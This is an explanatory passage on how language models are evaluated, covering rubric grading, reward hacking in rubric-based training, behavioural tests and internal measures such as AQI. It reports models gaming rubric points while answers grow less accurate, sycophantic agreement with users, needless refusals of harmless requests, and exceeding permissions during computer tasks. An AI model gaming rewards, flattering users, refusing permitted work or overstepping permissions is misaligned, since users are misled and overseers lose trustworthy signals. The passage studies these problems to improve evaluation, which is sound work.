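A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting one medical error into each of a set of model answers and changing nothing else. The errors included wrong doses, missed warnings and invented studies. In a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, reviewers with clinical training judged 80% of the time that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

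On HealthBench, the original and altered versions most often received the same score. With ties counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The original won a majority of pairs for only three of 13 types of error. In one example, multiplying a dose by 100 left the score unchanged.

Rubrics were better at detecting inserted errors when they included the specific fact that had been changed. But a rubric's writers can't list every wrong dose a model might give, so Farrow and colleagues tried checking each claim in an answer against web searches. On 380 pairs with tied rubric scores, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody verified whether those claims were wrong.

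### Do higher rubric scores mean preferred answers?

Rubrics written by people can predict preferences well. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels. They kept difficult pairs, such as those in which the rejected answer was much longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often several judges chose the preferred answer.

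| Judge | No rubric | Rubric by the judge | Rubric by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges could apply a good rubric but were poor at writing one. For example, one prompt asked for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular programming tools and rewarded an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query. Generating more rubrics per prompt did not help. The answer pairs were chosen to mislead judges that rely on appearance, so the gap between human and model rubrics may be smaller on ordinary answers.

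Criteria written for one prompt also seem to work better than general ones. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found this when predicting which of two research reports people preferred. In a small human study in *ProactBench* (2026), people compared answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with and without a rubric in its instructions. They chose the answer written with the rubric in 79.9% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties.

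Training a model to raise its rubric score is riskier, because the model can learn to earn points for things readers don't value. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with those it gave before training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

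The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the points in the training rubrics were for including something, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with shares of 76% and 22%. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that some parts of a rubric score fell during training while the total rose.

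*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to adding up the points. Its alternative, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, one group, with a weight of 18, might require urgent care and no aspirin, and another, with a weight of 15, might contain the remaining three criteria. Answer A would then score 18/33, or 55%, and answers B and C would each score 15/33, or 45%.

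The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method. They scored each trained model on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria and, separately, on the physicians' consensus criteria, which they had kept out of training.

| Version | Prompt-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

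Grouping recovered only part of the loss on the consensus criteria. The harm also depended on the task. In medicine, two language models that compared the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model, but in dialogue and writing both preferred the version trained on summed points. Neither study had people judge the trained models, so it is unclear how users would react.

### Testing one behaviour at a time

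Behavioural tests measure one tendency of a model rather than the overall quality of an answer. A test for sycophancy can present the same career plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who has doubts. If the model praises the plan in the first case and criticises it in the second, it is adapting its assessment to the user. The score might be the share of 200 plans on which this happens.

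A voter sees only one version of the conversation and may enjoy being agreed with. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. A higher win rate can therefore come partly from more sycophancy, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests.

Tests for needless refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 such prompts and 200 similar ones that a model should refuse. Evaluators need both sets, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the second. An average win rate can hide needless refusals or unsafe answers if few of its prompts involve safety.

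Calibration tests check whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose it claims 90% confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right, then claims 60% confidence on another 100 and gets 60 right. A common measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps:

0.5 · |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 · |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows calibration error on part of MMLU rising from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, based on the probabilities the model gave to answer options. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the confidence RLHF models state in words was often better calibrated than their probabilities. Good calibration does not guarantee useful answers, though, since a model that is right half the time can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 50% confidence.

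Variety is another quality that comparisons of single answers can't measure. If a model gives everyone the same five career ideas, that answer may win every comparison. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew several answers to each prompt and compared their wording and meaning. RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better than SFT models but gave much less varied answers.

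Later work found that different models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. More variety isn't always better, because a model can vary its answers by getting some of them wrong.

Developers publish results of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers sycophancy, hallucination and deception separately from dangerous capabilities. On its sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. Such tests can detect changes that a capability score would miss, but only in the situations the developer chose to test.

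Behavioural tests can also cover conduct that users never see. For example, a model might complete a task on someone's computer but exceed its permissions along the way. A user who sees only the finished work might still vote for that model.

### Matching the spread of preferences

A distributional measure compares how often a model gives each kind of answer with how many people want that kind. Suppose 60% of people want blunt career advice and 40% want encouragement. If p_i is the share of people who want style i and q_i is the share of the model's answers in that style, one measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance:

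distance = ½ · Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

| | Blunt answers | Encouraging answers | Distance | Win rate against model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| Model 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.4 | 54% |

Model 2 never gives the encouraging answer that the minority prefers, but it has the higher win rate. Model 1 also gives a blunt answer 60% of the time, and the two then tie. The other 40% of the time, model 1 is encouraging and 60% of people prefer model 2's answer. Model 2's win rate is therefore 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 54%.

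Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used a related distance in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) to compare models' answers to opinion polls with those of the American public. One OpenAI model tuned on human feedback assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, although the public was divided.

Matching the population's preferences perfectly does not necessarily please more people. Suppose 60% of users prefer one style and 40% prefer another. Without information about a user's preference, model 1, which uses the styles in those proportions, gives the right style 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Model 2, which always uses the more popular style, is right 60% of the time. Matching the population is more useful when a model has to represent a range of opinions or offer several drafts.

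Imai and colleagues estimate how much people vary in the strength of their preferences. Their version of DPO replaces the fixed β with a range of values learned from the preference data. When preferences in the data are fairly uniform, the range narrows towards a single value. The range describes the people who labelled the data and does not measure how varied the tuned model's answers are.

### Measures taken inside the model

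Some measures use the model's own probabilities or internal activity instead of judging its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which estimates how far a model already behaves as if it had been given a rubric. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, have it write answers, and compute the average log-probability per token of those answers with and without the rubric. If the averages are −1.0 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.2. A gap near zero means the rubric makes little difference.

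In four training runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with rubric scores from the three stronger judges, and it peaked within 100 training steps of when those scores peaked. It could therefore help developers decide when to stop training without paying for outside judges. But the gap tracks success on the rubric, including any flaws in the rubric. With a strong grader, it kept improving until the end of training, even though the same three judges preferred the original model when they had no rubric.

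The Alignment Quality Index (AQI) measures how well a model separates safe from unsafe text internally. To compute it, Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, feed the model prompts with safe and unsafe completions. Each pair produces a list of numbers, or vector, at every layer of the network. A weighted average across layers turns these into one vector per pair. The index is

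AQI = λ · (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) · CHI

where λ is normally 0.5. XBI, the Xie-Beni index, divides the average squared distance of the vectors from their own group's centre by the squared distance between the two centres. CHI, the Calinski-Harabasz index, compares the spread between the groups with the spread within them. Tight, distant groups give a low XBI, a high CHI and so a high AQI.

Suppose, for example, that each vector is a single number, with safe pairs at 0 and 2 and unsafe pairs at 5 and 7. Every point is 1 away from its group's centre, and the centres are 5 apart. XBI is then 1/25 = 0.04, and CHI is 12.5, so the AQI before any rescaling is 0.5 · 25 + 0.5 · 12.5 = 18.75.

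For two groups of equal size, as in Borah and colleagues' dataset, CHI = (n − 2)/4 · (1/XBI), where n is the number of points. The two parts therefore always rank models in the same order, so combining them adds no information, although Borah and colleagues present them as capturing different properties.

The published scores come from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and are rescaled to between 0 and 1. G-Eval is a score from GPT-4 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

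| Test | AQI | G-Eval | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| RLHF | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| SFT without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| DPO, tested with adversarial prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

All three measures rank the rows in the same order, but the last row is the first model under harder conditions, so the table covers only three models. In another test, further training on ordinary chat data lowered a DPO model's AQI from 0.85 to 0.68, while its G-Eval score barely changed. Borah and colleagues interpret this as an early warning of weaker safety, but they do not show that the model's answers later became less safe.

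High scores are hard to interpret because the safe and unsafe prompts cover different topics. The safe prompts come from MMLU and include questions such as which element has the symbol Fe, while the unsafe ones come from collections of hateful, violent or illegal requests. A model could separate the two sets by topic without any tendency to respond safely. Borah and colleagues also train the layer weights to push the two groups apart, which biases the measure towards separation. They acknowledge that scores from different model families are not directly comparable.

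AQI also does not account for how randomly a model picks its words. When the researchers increased this randomness, AQI fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, while G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42. They consider AQI's stability an advantage, but users receive the sampled answers, which GPT-4 rated much lower at the higher randomness.

A model could separate safe from unsafe requests perfectly and still comply with the unsafe ones, or refuse both kinds. AQI also doesn't measure most of what people want from an answer. For example, five concrete career steps and five ways of saying "stay positive" are both safe, so a model could have the same AQI whichever it tends to write.
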